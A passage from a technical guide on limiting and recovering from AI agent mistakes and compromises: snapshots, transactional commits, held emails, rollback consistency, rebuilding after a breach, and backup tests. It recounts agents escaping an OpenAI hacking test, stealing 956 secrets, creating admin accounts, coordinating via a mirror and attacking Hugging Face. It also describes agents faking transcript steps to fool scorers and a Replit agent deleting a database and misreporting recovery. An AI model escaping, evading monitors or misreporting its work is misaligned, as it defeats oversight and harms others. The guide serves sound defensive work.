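These differences matter most when an agent rolls back constantly. Snapshots and rollbacks took up 41.5% of the running time with E2B, compared with 1–2% for DeltaBox. Speed matters much less for undoing an occasional mistake. Taking 200 snapshots with E2B would add about three and a half minutes to a task, which is acceptable for an agent that works unattended for hours.

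DeltaBox's snapshots cover the agent's programs and the project folder but not the virtual machine's kernel or files elsewhere on the machine, so anything the agent writes outside the folder survives a rollback. DeltaBox also keeps the snapshots inside the virtual machine, where an agent that took control of the machine could delete them. Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox's speed and correctness but not its resistance to a hostile agent. They acknowledge that it cannot undo anything on a remote service.

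### Transactions that commit after a check

With snapshots alone, someone still has to decide when to roll back. A transaction builds that decision into the procedure by keeping the agent's changes provisional until they pass a check. If they pass, the software commits them, making them permanent. Otherwise, it rolls them back. Databases have worked this way for decades. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole task, committing the changes only if the task meets its conditions and breaks no rule that must always hold.

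Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, tried a simple version that treats each command as a transaction:

1. A set of rules sorts the commands. Harmless ones run immediately, and the software refuses known destructive ones.
2. Before running any other command, the software copies the project folder.
3. It runs the command.
4. If the command reports an error, the software puts the copy back. Otherwise it deletes the copy.

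Yan tested this with ten scenarios on a 250 MB Python project. Half of the scenarios were ordinary work, and the rest involved errors, destructive commands or conflicting packages. The software handled all 20 attempts correctly in each of four categories, including 20 rollbacks after failed commands. This is encouraging but modest evidence, because a system that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing 20 tests in a row.

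Installing a package took 6.51 seconds with this protection and 4.69 seconds without it. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but those times imply about 39%. Copying the folder took most of the extra 1.82 seconds, so a copy-on-write snapshot would probably reduce the overhead.

The check is a more serious weakness than the delay. If a command deletes the wrong folder without reporting an error, the software then deletes the copy that could have undone the damage. The command that removed the DataTalks.Club database also worked as intended. Yan's method protects only files in the project folder, so it leaves running programs out of sync with the restored files and cannot reverse changes to remote services.

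It is better to check what the whole task would change. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent edits a private working copy of the files, and its messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. When the task ends, Cordon examines the file changes, the outbox and the origin of the information in them, then either commits everything or discards everything.

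This can reveal problems that are not visible in any single step. An agent investigating an outage might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log and prepare a message for colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message may disclose the key. In another example from the paper, a clean-up command stays inside a permitted folder but deletes far more files than the rules allow. At that point the files are missing only from the working copy, so Cordon can discard the deletions.

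Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each led to a harmful action. An unprotected agent carried out all 45 actions. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, missed 26 and detected the other five only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. However, the researchers built the tasks around five kinds of failure that Cordon's rules cover, so the result shows that the rules work as intended but is weak evidence about failures nobody anticipated.

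### Effects outside the sandbox

Like backups, snapshots cannot recall an email or undo a payment, because the agent's operator does not control the recipient's mailbox or the bank. For the same reason, they cannot undo most requests to another company's service. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep running between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works (6%) offered any rollback mechanism.

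The usual remedy is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund for a charge or a cancellation for a reservation. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a hotel and a rental car but then fails to get a flight. The software cancels the car and the hotel, starting with whichever depends on the other, so that it doesn't cancel something a later reservation still needs.

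Compensation rarely restores the original situation completely. The hotel may charge a fee, and the customer may see two entries on a bank statement. The compensating action can also fail, for example if the deadline for free cancellation has passed.

Reversing a change exactly may do new damage. HYCU's *AI Resilience Part 5*, a blog post by a backup vendor, gives the example of an agent that wrongly lowers the value of a sales opportunity. Other systems then recalculate the company's forecast and reassign staff, while a salesperson adds notes from an important meeting to the same record. Restoring the old record would erase the notes and leave the forecast and staffing wrong. Someone has to correct the value, keep the notes and decide whether to redo the forecast and staff assignments. HYCU has a product to sell, but the problem is real for any shared system.

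Before an agent starts work, its operator can sort the actions it may take into three classes:

| Class | Example at the booking company | How to undo it | When to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Edit code or a staging setting | Roll back | Immediately |
| Compensable | Reserve a room at a partner hotel | Cancel, perhaps for a fee | Immediately if the task needs the confirmation, otherwise at the end |
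| Irreversible | Email customers or send their data to a partner | Nothing fully undoes it | After the whole task has passed its check |

Whether an action is reversible, compensable or irreversible can depend on the set-up. For example, a deletion delay makes deleting a database reversible until the delay ends. Charging a customer's card is compensable, but money transferred to a fraudster may never be recovered. When the class is unclear, the operator should assume that the action is irreversible.

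### Holding irreversible actions until the end

Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent emails a customer in the third. If each of the seven later steps independently has a 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. The customer would then have received an email about something that did not happen. If the software holds the email until it has checked that the other steps succeeded, these failures can't cause a false email, although mistakes that the check misses still can.

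Mohammadi and colleagues built this into Atomix, software that relays an agent's requests to its tools. Atomix runs reversible actions immediately. When the agent tries to send an email, Atomix queues the email and tells the agent that it is queued. Atomix then sends the email if the task commits or deletes it if the task fails.

One experiment compared several methods in 500 trials where the task failed and its message should not have gone out. Without protection, all 500 messages went out. Compensation alone let 400 through, because it acts only after the message has gone. Repeating work from a snapshot let 200 through, and Atomix let none through. Every method delivered all 500 messages in a separate set of trials where the task succeeded, so Atomix's result did not come from blocking legitimate messages.

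Atomix also did well in a test of ordinary recovery, where 30% of tool calls failed. It completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) cleanly, while compensation alone, no protection and most other methods completed at most 7%. Repeating work from a snapshot completed 16, but this method cannot hold back a message.

Holding actions has four main limits:

- It depends on correct classification. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately put the messages in the wrong class, 300 of 500 went out.
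- It works only for actions that pass through the queue. If the agent has its own password for the email server, it can send messages directly. The credential broker is a good place for the queue, because the agent already depends on it for access.
- Some tasks need an answer before they can continue. An agent cannot enter a payment's confirmation number into a record while the payment is still waiting.
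- Two held actions cannot always succeed or fail together. If the software sends an email and the payment then fails, the email has already gone. The company can reduce the harm by taking the payment first and confirming it afterwards.

### Rollbacks to a state that never existed

Even a perfectly restored snapshot can leave the agent in a situation that could never have arisen in normal work. Wu and colleagues, who studied this problem in August 2026, model an agent system as a set of components that change separately, such as the conversation, the project files and the running tools. A snapshot covers some of these components. They treat everything beyond the agent system, including other companies' services, as the outside world.

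If the software takes a snapshot at time *t*₀ and rolls back at time *t*₁, the agent resumes from:

*X* = (*K* at *t*₀, *U*, *W* at *t*₁)

*K* stands for the components in the snapshot, *U* for those it leaves out, and *W* for the outside world. The components in *U* may be in their current state or may have restarted from an older one, so *X* can combine states from three different times.

Wu and colleagues call the missing property execution continuity. It requires that the facts, approvals and results an agent keeps after a rollback could all have come from a single run without one. A rollback can violate this by combining states that never existed together. It can also allow a step that an uninterrupted run would not, such as a second payment under a single approval.

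They identified five ways this happens and tested for them in five agent frameworks. LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent's progress and conversation, Hermes and Cline save the project files, and E2B saves a whole virtual machine. Each framework ran the same 347 tasks, for a total of 1,735 runs. After each run, the researchers rolled back to one randomly chosen snapshot and checked for all five problems.

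| Problem | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot leaves out part of the agent's state | The agent remembers checking a settings file, but the file has restarted from an older version | 67.2% |
| Parts of the restored state come from different times | The note "tests passed" dates from after a repair, and the code from before it | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A saved mailing list still includes someone who has left the company | 11.4% |
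| Repeating a step gives a different result | A random selection of tests finds a fault the first time and misses it the second | 67.7% |
| The agent forgets an outside action | The agent creates a cloud credential, forgets it in the rollback and creates another | 2.3% |

All 489 cases in which the restored state mixed parts from different times came from Hermes and Cline, which can return the files and the conversation to different points. E2B had neither this problem nor missing state, because it saves the files and memory of the whole machine together. But this larger snapshot did not prevent the other problems. Repeated steps gave different results in about half of E2B's runs (175 of 347).

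Wu and colleagues counted a difference if it could change the outcome of the task, and language models often give different answers to the same request, so these percentages are not accident rates. The 2.3% for forgotten actions is probably too low for agents that do business with other companies, since most of the test tasks involved only local files and simulated environments.

In a separate test, researchers wrote 96 tasks that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources, and interrupted each one between the agent taking the action and saving its progress. Recovery usually went wrong whichever step came first. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 tasks, typically because the agent repeated an action it had already completed. When it saved first, recovery went wrong in 93, typically because the agent skipped an action it had not yet taken.

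Preventing a duplicate payment when an agent repeats a request after a rollback requires support from the outside service. Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a unique code sent with a request. If a second request arrives with the same code, the service treats it as a repeat and does not pay again. The agent's software has to create and save the code before the snapshot, or derive it from the task and step. Otherwise, the rollback would erase the code, and the repeated request would carry a new one.

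Wu and colleagues also recommend keeping a lasting record of outside actions. If this record is stored separately from the snapshot, the agent can check it after a rollback to see what it has already done. Saved notes should contain exact times, versions and names. The researchers found 1,357 vague references in the agents' saved state, including 222 uses of "now", which refers to a different time after a rollback. More precise notes about the procedure, the conditions for success and the software environment would also make a repeated step less likely to turn out differently.

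The booking company can apply most of this with little new software. Before each risky command, it could take a snapshot of the agent's whole virtual machine from the host, where the agent cannot delete it. The broker could hold customer emails until the task passes its check and keep its own record of every outside request. Each test result and each engineer's approval should name the exact version of the code it covers, so that the pipeline rejects it if a rollback has changed the code. After any rollback, the agent should check the broker's record before it contacts an outside service again.

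## Restoring a clean state after a compromise

A rollback is enough when somebody notices a mistake within minutes and knows which snapshot predates it. After a compromise, an agent may have been active for weeks, copied passwords and changed systems that no snapshot covers. The operator then has to treat everything within the agent's reach as suspect and rebuild from the recovery store, in roughly this order:

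1. Stop the agents.
2. Cut their access.
3. Preserve the evidence.
4. Establish when the harm began.
5. Choose a restore point.
6. Rebuild in an isolated recovery environment, from trusted sources.
7. Replace every secret the agents could have read.
8. Check the result.
9. Reconnect it in stages.
10. Re-enter legitimate work done since the restore point.

OpenAI went through much of this procedure twice in July 2026. The first recovery held for less than two days.

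### OpenAI's two recoveries

During an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, some of the agents escaped their test environment through flaws in the internal package mirror and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report shows there were earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an unusual scan of the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the mirror as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

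On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the mirror down. The next day, investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the mirror offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt mirror came online early on 6 July, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet again.

The rebuild itself seems to have been sound. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the new mirror was a fresh installation with an empty cache, though their only source for this was OpenAI. OpenAI had also closed the route agents had used to become administrators.

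But OpenAI had put the clean service back into the conditions that had led to the compromise. The mirror's software had other flaws that nobody had found, and the test still contained the impossible tasks that had driven agents to look for a way out. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board.

The second recovery began with an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secret store, took control of a host machine and created an administrator account. OpenAI then reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised and started a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages.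 OpenAI gives no date for the end of the rebuild.

Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI contacted the company about it, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it closed the route in, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the affected credentials.

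Most of the evidence about OpenAI's response comes from the company itself. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but Wijk and colleagues agreed not to assess the investigation or the planned repairs.

### Stopping the agents

The person on call should be able to stop any agent without asking permission. The usual mistake at this step is to wait until somebody is certain of a compromise. Stopping an agent over a false alarm loses a few hours of its work, but a real compromise can spread widely in that time.

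OpenAI has moved towards this rule. On-call teams must now pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 19 July, that would have stopped the agents at about 12:33, more than two hours before they read the 956 secrets, if somebody had rated the alert as serious. OpenAI is also working on ending tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

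Responders should stop an agent from outside, for example by pausing its virtual machine from the host, because asking the agent to stop depends on its cooperation. Pausing the machine is better than deleting it because pausing preserves the contents of memory for the investigation.

Programs that an agent starts can keep running after it stops. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had set up small programs to send information to the message board after the agents had finished. Responders should therefore also suspend scheduled jobs, pipelines and anything else the agent could write to.

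### Cutting access all at once

Responders often revoke credentials one by one as they discover them, which gives an intruder time to adapt. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, some of them noticed. One considered creating a new token, and another posted on the message board that a token had stopped working. The attack was already winding down, but agents with other working credentials could have switched to those after such a warning.

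It is safer to list the credentials first, using the map of the agent's reach, and then revoke all of them within a few minutes while blocking the network. If any agents are still running, the network block comes before the list is made.

Some of the access may be through systems that other companies control. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents ran their whole campaign from a third party's compromised test environment. Hugging Face had to ask Modal, the cloud company hosting that environment, to lock the agents out. An operator should keep emergency contacts for its main suppliers in the recovery set.

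Cutting access can take a service offline, so the decision belongs to one incident lead whom management has authorised in advance. A post-mortem on the incident calls for a named human owner for each agent and for shutdown authority agreed beforehand, according to Rob T. Lee, one of its co-authors and a former chief of research at the training organisation SANS. At the booking company, the on-call engineer could pause the agent's machine and disable the deployment role, but the incident lead would decide whether to close the booking site.

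### Preserving the evidence

An intruder's accounts and files are often the best record of what happened, so before anyone cleans up, responders should copy the disks, memory, logs and agent conversations to storage that the agents could never reach. The incident lead decides when copying is complete and cleaning may start. Few people should have access to the copies, since they may contain customer records and working passwords.

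Preserving files helped OpenAI identify its own agents as the attackers. The agents had stored files in someone else's account at an outside hosting service, and OpenAI preserved those files when it removed them. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files. When they told Hugging Face on 20 July, they learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in at the company.

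Automatic clean-up can destroy evidence before anyone looks at it. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied were missing some of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset. The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times. An operator can avoid both problems by suspending automatic resets when an incident begins and by keeping a log outside the sandbox that records the time of every action.

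There may be too much evidence for people to read. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. This analysis took hours instead of days and sent no stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

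AI analysis has its own risks. Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it made errors, showed poor judgement and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so they could not rule out that it had misled them. An investigator should use a model other than the suspect one where possible, and a person should verify any finding that determines which backup the company restores.

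### The agent's account of what happened

Asking the agent what it did is quick, but a wrong answer can hinder recovery. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor trying out the coding service Replit, reported that its agent had deleted a production database although he had told it to make no changes. The agent told him that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data, which he might have given up on if he had believed the agent.

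A language model can produce a confident statement about a backup system without having checked it, so the agent may not have intended to deceive him. Its answer may suggest where to look, but someone should test every claim about what is lost.

Transcripts are better evidence than an agent's recollection, but agents can sometimes falsify transcripts too. About 7% of the transcripts in Wijk and colleagues' collection contained faked steps, where the transcript showed one command while another ran. All the fakes they found were small tests by agents trying to fool an automatic scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. Both accounts could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts, but neither explains the difference.

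Investigators should therefore compare a transcript with records from the systems that received the agent's requests. At the booking company, these are the credential broker's log, the cloud provider's log and the database's record of changes. If the transcript shows a harmless query at 14:05 and the database recorded 300 changed bookings, investigators should rely on the database's record.

Agents can also leave misleading traces by accident. According to Lee, Hugging Face's responders had to sort through agents' monologues and pieces of test code that looked like rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep in an operating system.

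### Establishing when the harm began

The date of the first alert is rarely the date of the first harm. OpenAI's investigators kept finding earlier signs:

| Event | Date | Days before the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents become administrators of the mirror for the first time | 26 June | 23 |
| An agent posts the first request for help on the mirror | 12 May | 68 |
| An agent writes a file to the mirror for the first time | 20 April | 90 |

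The booking company has a 34-day limit for noticing harm, so it would be certain of having a clean copy from before the first of these dates, but not from before the other two. The right date depends on what the company wants to restore. A stray file from April may not matter when restoring a database, but it matters to someone who wants storage that no agent has ever written to.

Early signs of a compromise often look harmless at the time. Lee says that the probes against Hugging Face were individually too weak to trigger an escalation. Investigators should start from the earliest confirmed harmful action, then search older logs for the same accounts, addresses and file names. They then propose a date for the start of the compromise and say how confident they are, and the incident lead accepts the date or asks for more work.

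When logs are incomplete, backups can help show when the damage began. Suppose the booking company has 35 daily copies and can recognise the damage, such as prices that do not match customers' payments. The team restores the middle copy onto an isolated machine and tests it. If that copy is clean, the damage began later, so the team next tests the copy halfway between it and the newest. If it is damaged, the team tests an older one. Repeating this finds the last clean copy in at most six tests, which take about 4.2 hours of copying. Testing all 35 in turn would take about 24 hours. The method works only if the damage remains in every later copy.

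### Choosing a restore point

An older copy is more likely to be clean but loses more work. Suppose the investigators conclude that the booking company's agent began changing bookings 12 days ago. The last copy from before that date is safe but lacks about 12 days of legitimate bookings. A copy from six days ago would lose half as much, but somebody would have to find and reverse the agent's changes from the first six days.

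Whoever is responsible for the bookings should choose which backup to restore, because the decision means weighing lost business against the risk of keeping false records. Technicians under pressure tend to choose the newest copy that starts without errors. The investigators should explain how sure they are of the date of the compromise.

Different parts of a system can have different restore points. The company might restore the source code from 30 days ago, in case later copies contain hidden changes, and the bookings from 12 days ago. It then has to check that the older code can read the newer database.

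### The isolated recovery environment

An isolated recovery environment is a set of accounts, machines and networks with no connection to the compromised systems, where a team rebuilds and checks everything before anyone uses it. Restoring directly into the old environment is risky because anything the agent left there can damage the restored copy within minutes.

The booking company could create a new cloud account that the old accounts and the old identity provider cannot control. Its two backup administrators would work from freshly installed computers. The new account would have no outgoing network connections at first, and it could read the backups but not change them.

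Everything in this environment has to come from a trusted source. Operating systems and packages should come from their original publishers, and infrastructure definitions and source code from the recovery store. The old pipeline should stay off because it may insert a harmful change into every program it builds. The head of infrastructure decides which sources count as trusted, and a second person should approve any exception.

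Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images because responders could not distinguish leftover test code from real rootkits. Rebuilding replaces many machines that probably work, but Lee argues that it is better than trying to reconstruct an attack path that an AI system may partly have invented. He also tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for the post-mortem because he co-wrote it.

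A company that rebuilds still needs to investigate. If it does not know how the agent got in, it may rebuild the same weakness, as OpenAI's first recovery shows. Hugging Face rebuilt machines and also closed the flaws that had let the agents in.

Source code needs a separate check because a clean machine will still run harmful code. During the intrusion, agents changed one of Hugging Face's private repositories and opened a draft proposal, which was closed without being merged. Hugging Face says it verified that its published packages and container images were clean. The booking company should compare its repository with the locked copy and have engineers review every change since the restore point, including changes an engineer has already approved.

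### Memory, prompts and indexes

An agent's saved state, including its memory, needs to be clean as well as the machine it runs on. If the booking company starts a fresh machine but reconnects the old memory, any instruction an attacker planted in that memory will be active again from the first task.

The safest choice is to start the agent with empty memory. If its saved notes are valuable, a person can restore a version from before the compromise and read later notes one at a time before adding them. The system prompt and tool settings should come from the last version a person reviewed. Whoever normally approves changes to the agent's permissions should approve this version too.

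It is usually best to delete a retrieval index and rebuild it, but only after removing any planted documents from the collection, or the new index will contain them too. If outsiders can add documents, for example by emailing the company, the team should also check documents that arrived before the first known harm, because a planted instruction may sit unused for weeks.

Any place where one agent can leave text for another works as memory, even if nobody designed it to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how, on 19 July, agents from another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left and used it to become administrators. OpenAI adds that they also found code for forging credentials, and that all of this material was in parts of the mirror's cache that anyone on the network could read. Replacing the model would not have solved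 this problem, because the new model's agents could have read the same files.

### Model checkpoints

Files and databases are clean if nobody has made a harmful change to them. But a model checkpoint can be unchanged since its developers saved it and still produce harmful behaviour that the model learned in training.

For example, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI's main model in this incident began training on 11 June, with access to the mirror and the messages that earlier agents had left there. OpenAI later found that its agents probed their environment increasingly often during part of the training, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour because it helped agents complete tasks.

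This may partly explain why emptying the mirror on 6 July achieved so little. The messages disappeared, but the model had already learned from an environment where agents exchanged them. Two days later, an agent started the main message board, and Wijk and colleagues found that this agent did not know about an earlier board. OpenAI thinks training probably made the idea more obvious to it.

Because the behaviour grew gradually, no date separates good checkpoints from bad ones. The cautious choice is to restore the last checkpoint from before the training run began and repair the training environment before starting again. Going back that far may waste weeks of expensive computing. The developer could instead keep the newer checkpoint and train the behaviour away, which saves time, but must then show that the behaviour is gone.

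A checkpoint that passes tests under careful instructions may still misbehave under simpler ones. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products, even though the weights were the same. Developers should therefore test a checkpoint in the least protected set-up in which anyone will run it.

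Developers also have to find every copy of the affected model and every model derived from it. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving this family of models, but it then found another little-used checkpoint running and shut it down on 29 July. It stopped training and using models derived from the main one, moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the copies left in their original locations and began changing their keys. Developers also need to find and restrict transcripts from the affected period, because a later model could learn the behaviour from them. A safety team should decide whether to use such a checkpoint again, and that team should not report to the research team waiting for it.

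The booking company uses a hosted model, so it can't restore the weights. If an attacker hijacked the agent with planted text, the weights have not changed, and clearing the agent's memory is more important. If the model misbehaved without being attacked, the company can report it to the provider and switch to another model.

### Replacing secrets

Responders should replace every secret an agent could have read, not only the passwords they know it used, because a copied password leaves no trace until somebody uses it. Hugging Face began replacing credentials beyond those affected, as a precaution. The 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI included credentials for its security monitoring tool, so responders need to replace the credentials for monitoring systems too.

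The order is important, because some secrets can create others. A service may use a signing key to mark its access tokens as genuine, and anyone with that key can produce new tokens at will. Deleting the 22 administrator accounts would not have kept out an agent that still had a working signing key. A sensible order is:

1. Signing keys and the identity provider's administrator credentials.
2. Accounts and tokens created during the compromise, including long-lived ones.
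3. Passwords and keys for databases, cloud services and other software.
4. Credentials that customers or partners have to replace themselves.

Agents regained administrator access to OpenAI's mirror on 19 July with a stolen signing key. OpenAI had rebuilt the mirror on 6 July, and its list of events dates the theft of the signing key to 13 July. The report does not date the key material that agents found on 19 July, but the cache that held it had been empty on 6 July. The material therefore very probably came from the later theft, not from a failure to replace the key during the rebuild.

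A stolen key remains useful until somebody notices the theft or the key expires. This one had apparently worked for six days. If the mirror had changed its signing key automatically every day and rejected tokens signed with old keys, the stolen copy would have stopped working within a day, although an agent with continuing access could have stolen the new key too.

The team should create new secrets inside the recovery environment and never send them through the old systems. It should then test the old secrets to confirm that they fail. Backup encryption keys are an exception because locked copies still need the old key. The company should use a new key for new copies and keep the old one offline until the last old copy expires.

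Each system's owner replaces its secrets, and the incident lead sets the order. Nobody should be able to skip a secret just because replacing it is inconvenient. If a partner needs a week to change a shared password, the connection to that partner should stay closed until it does.

### Checking the result

A restored system that starts and looks normal may still contain altered records or a hidden account. The booking company should count its bookings, compare their totals with the payment company's records and check a random sample by hand. It should also run the software for several hours with the network blocked and see which outside addresses it tries to contact.

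Someone who did not rebuild the system should approve the result, because people tend to overlook their own mistakes. That person needs the authority to make the team restore from an older copy.

Early conclusions about the extent of a compromise often change. Lee wrote in July that, according to Hugging Face, nobody had taken user data, but OpenAI's August report describes agents downloading a private 731 MB file from a user's account. A company should tell its customers what it has confirmed so far and keep investigating after the system is running again.

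### Reconnecting in stages

After the checks succeed, reconnecting one part at a time limits the damage from any new problem and makes it easier to see which connection caused it, but there is pressure to reopen everything at once. OpenAI now approves each kind of work separately before it can restart, and did not automatically resume even lower-risk hacking tests.

The booking company could proceed as follows:

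1. Employees read the restored bookings, and nobody can change them.
2. A few employees make and cancel test bookings.
3. One small group of customers uses the site for several hours.
4. All customers return, and engineers install changes by hand.
5. The pipeline restarts.
6. The agent returns with read-only access, and later regains permission to propose changes.

The team restores the agent last because the company can operate without it. Before doing so, the team should be able to name the weakness that allowed the harm and the control that now prevents it. OpenAI could not have done this on 7 July, when its leaders did not yet understand how the agents had been communicating.

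An executive who is not responsible for the delayed work should approve each stage. OpenAI's plan calls for clearer rules about who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve restoration.

### Re-entering later work

The restored database lacks 12 days of bookings, most of them genuine. Copying the newer records from the damaged database would be the quickest way to recover them, but it would also bring back the agent's changes. The team should keep the damaged database as evidence and accept a booking from it only if an independent source, such as a payment record or a confirmation email, confirms the details.

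Suppose the company takes 1,500 bookings a day, or 18,000 over 12 days. If a program can match 97% of them with payments, people have to check the other 540. At three minutes each, this takes 27 hours of work. The booking staff should decide the doubtful cases because they know the customers and can call them. They can start with customers arriving in the next few days.

The program should enter bookings through the application's normal checks, with outgoing emails and payments switched off. Otherwise, customers might receive a second confirmation or pay twice. Staff also have to repeat any erasures that customers requested during those 12 days.

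### A time budget

Copying the 500 GB database at 200 MB per second would take about 42 minutes. The other figures below are invented but plausible for a small team that has prepared well.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent and cut access | 0.5 |
| Preserve evidence | 2 |
| Find when the harm began and choose a copy, including trial restores | 12 |
| Build clean accounts, machines and a pipeline | 8 |
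| Copy the database | 0.7 |
| Replace secrets | 4 |
| Check the result | 6 |
| Reconnect the site for customers | 4 |
| **Total** | **37.2** |

Copying takes about 2% of the total time, so doubling the storage speed would save only 21 minutes. If two people built the clean environment while two others investigated, the company would save eight hours and reopen after about 29 hours. If the final check showed that the chosen copy was damaged, copying and checking another would add nearly seven hours.

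If the cloud backups are gone, the 11-hour upload from the disk in the safe would raise the total to more than 47 hours. The budget also leaves out the 27 hours of manual work on doubtful bookings, most of which can wait until the site reopens.

Real recoveries often take much longer. UniSuper needed almost two weeks to restore its last service, and Rubrik's median for ransomware recovery was 20 days. On this time budget, the booking company would miss a 24-hour recovery time objective even if copying took no time. It could accept a longer outage, prepare more of the clean environment in advance, or take new bookings through a simple form on a separate system until the full site is ready.

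## Testing that the limits and the backups hold

On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts source code, mistakenly deleted the live copy of its main database while repairing the standby copy. He stopped the command within a second or two, but it had already removed about 300 GB. GitLab had four ways to recover the database, and its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains what happened when the team tried to use its backups.

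| Means of recovery | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Daily backup in Amazon's S3 storage | The bucket was empty. The backup program was for an older version of the database and stopped with an error every time. |
| Standby copy | Engineers had wiped it during the repair. |
| Disk snapshots at Microsoft's cloud | Nobody had turned them on for the database servers, because the other backups seemed sufficient. |
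| Daily snapshot for the staging environment | It worked, but it was almost 24 hours old. |

The backup job had sent an email after each failure, but the receiving server rejected the emails because they lacked a valid signature. Nobody was responsible for the backups, so nobody had tested them.

An engineer happened to have taken an extra snapshot for an unrelated experiment about six hours before the deletion. GitLab restored that snapshot but still lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Copying the data back took about 18 hours because staging used cheap disks that ran at around 60 megabits per second. At that speed, copying the booking company's 500 GB would take 18.5 hours, but its time budget allows only 42 minutes.

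In a similar failure in October 2026, the production company Mastiff lost the edited season of the Swedish TV show *The Challenge Sverige* about five weeks before its premiere, and the broadcaster TV4 postponed the show to 2027. Anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted everything, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

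TV4 disputes this. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then denied that an agent had acted on its own, and later that day TV4 blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* adds that TV4's own news department had at first repeated the newspaper's version. The programme director's denial did not rule out an employee using an AI tool badly, but the final statement did. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

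The programme director said that Mastiff's backup had failed, and nobody has contradicted her. The raw footage survived, but editors have to repeat several hundred days of work. A trial restore would probably have revealed the backup failure in time, whoever or whatever deleted the files.

Four tests cover most of what can go wrong with the limits on an agent and the backups behind them.

### Trying to destroy a backup

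The first test uses the agent's own credentials to attack a backup. An administrator puts a small backup of invented data in the recovery store, with its own encryption key and the same lock as the real backups. A script in the agent's environment then tries to delete the test backup, overwrite it, shorten its retention period and delete its key. The script repeats these attempts with every other identity on the map that the agent could reach, including the deployment role in the booking company's case. A script is more reliable than asking the agent to try, because the agent might refuse or give up early.

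The script must target only the test copy, since some of its attempts may succeed. The test should not include an attempt to close the recovery account. Administrators can instead read the account's policies to check who has permission to close it.

The company passes if the test copy is still intact and readable, and if each attempt sets off an alert within, say, 15 minutes. The administrator has to inspect the copy itself because S3 can return a success response to a deletion request while keeping the locked version. A misspelled file name in the script can also cause an error that looks like a refusal, so the administrator should first check that the script can delete an unlocked copy using credentials that allow deletion.

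### Restoring everything into an empty account

In the second test, people who did not write the recovery instructions rebuild the whole service in a new cloud account using only the recovery set. They are not allowed to use the old accounts, the staff chat or files on their own laptops. Someone picks the backup at random, because a team that always restores the newest copy won't find out whether the older ones can be restored.

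The restored service should have no outgoing connections, or it might email real customers. GitLab removed webhooks, which are automatic messages to other services, from each staging snapshot so that tests would not trigger them. It therefore had to recover the webhooks separately after the outage, and this took about another hour.

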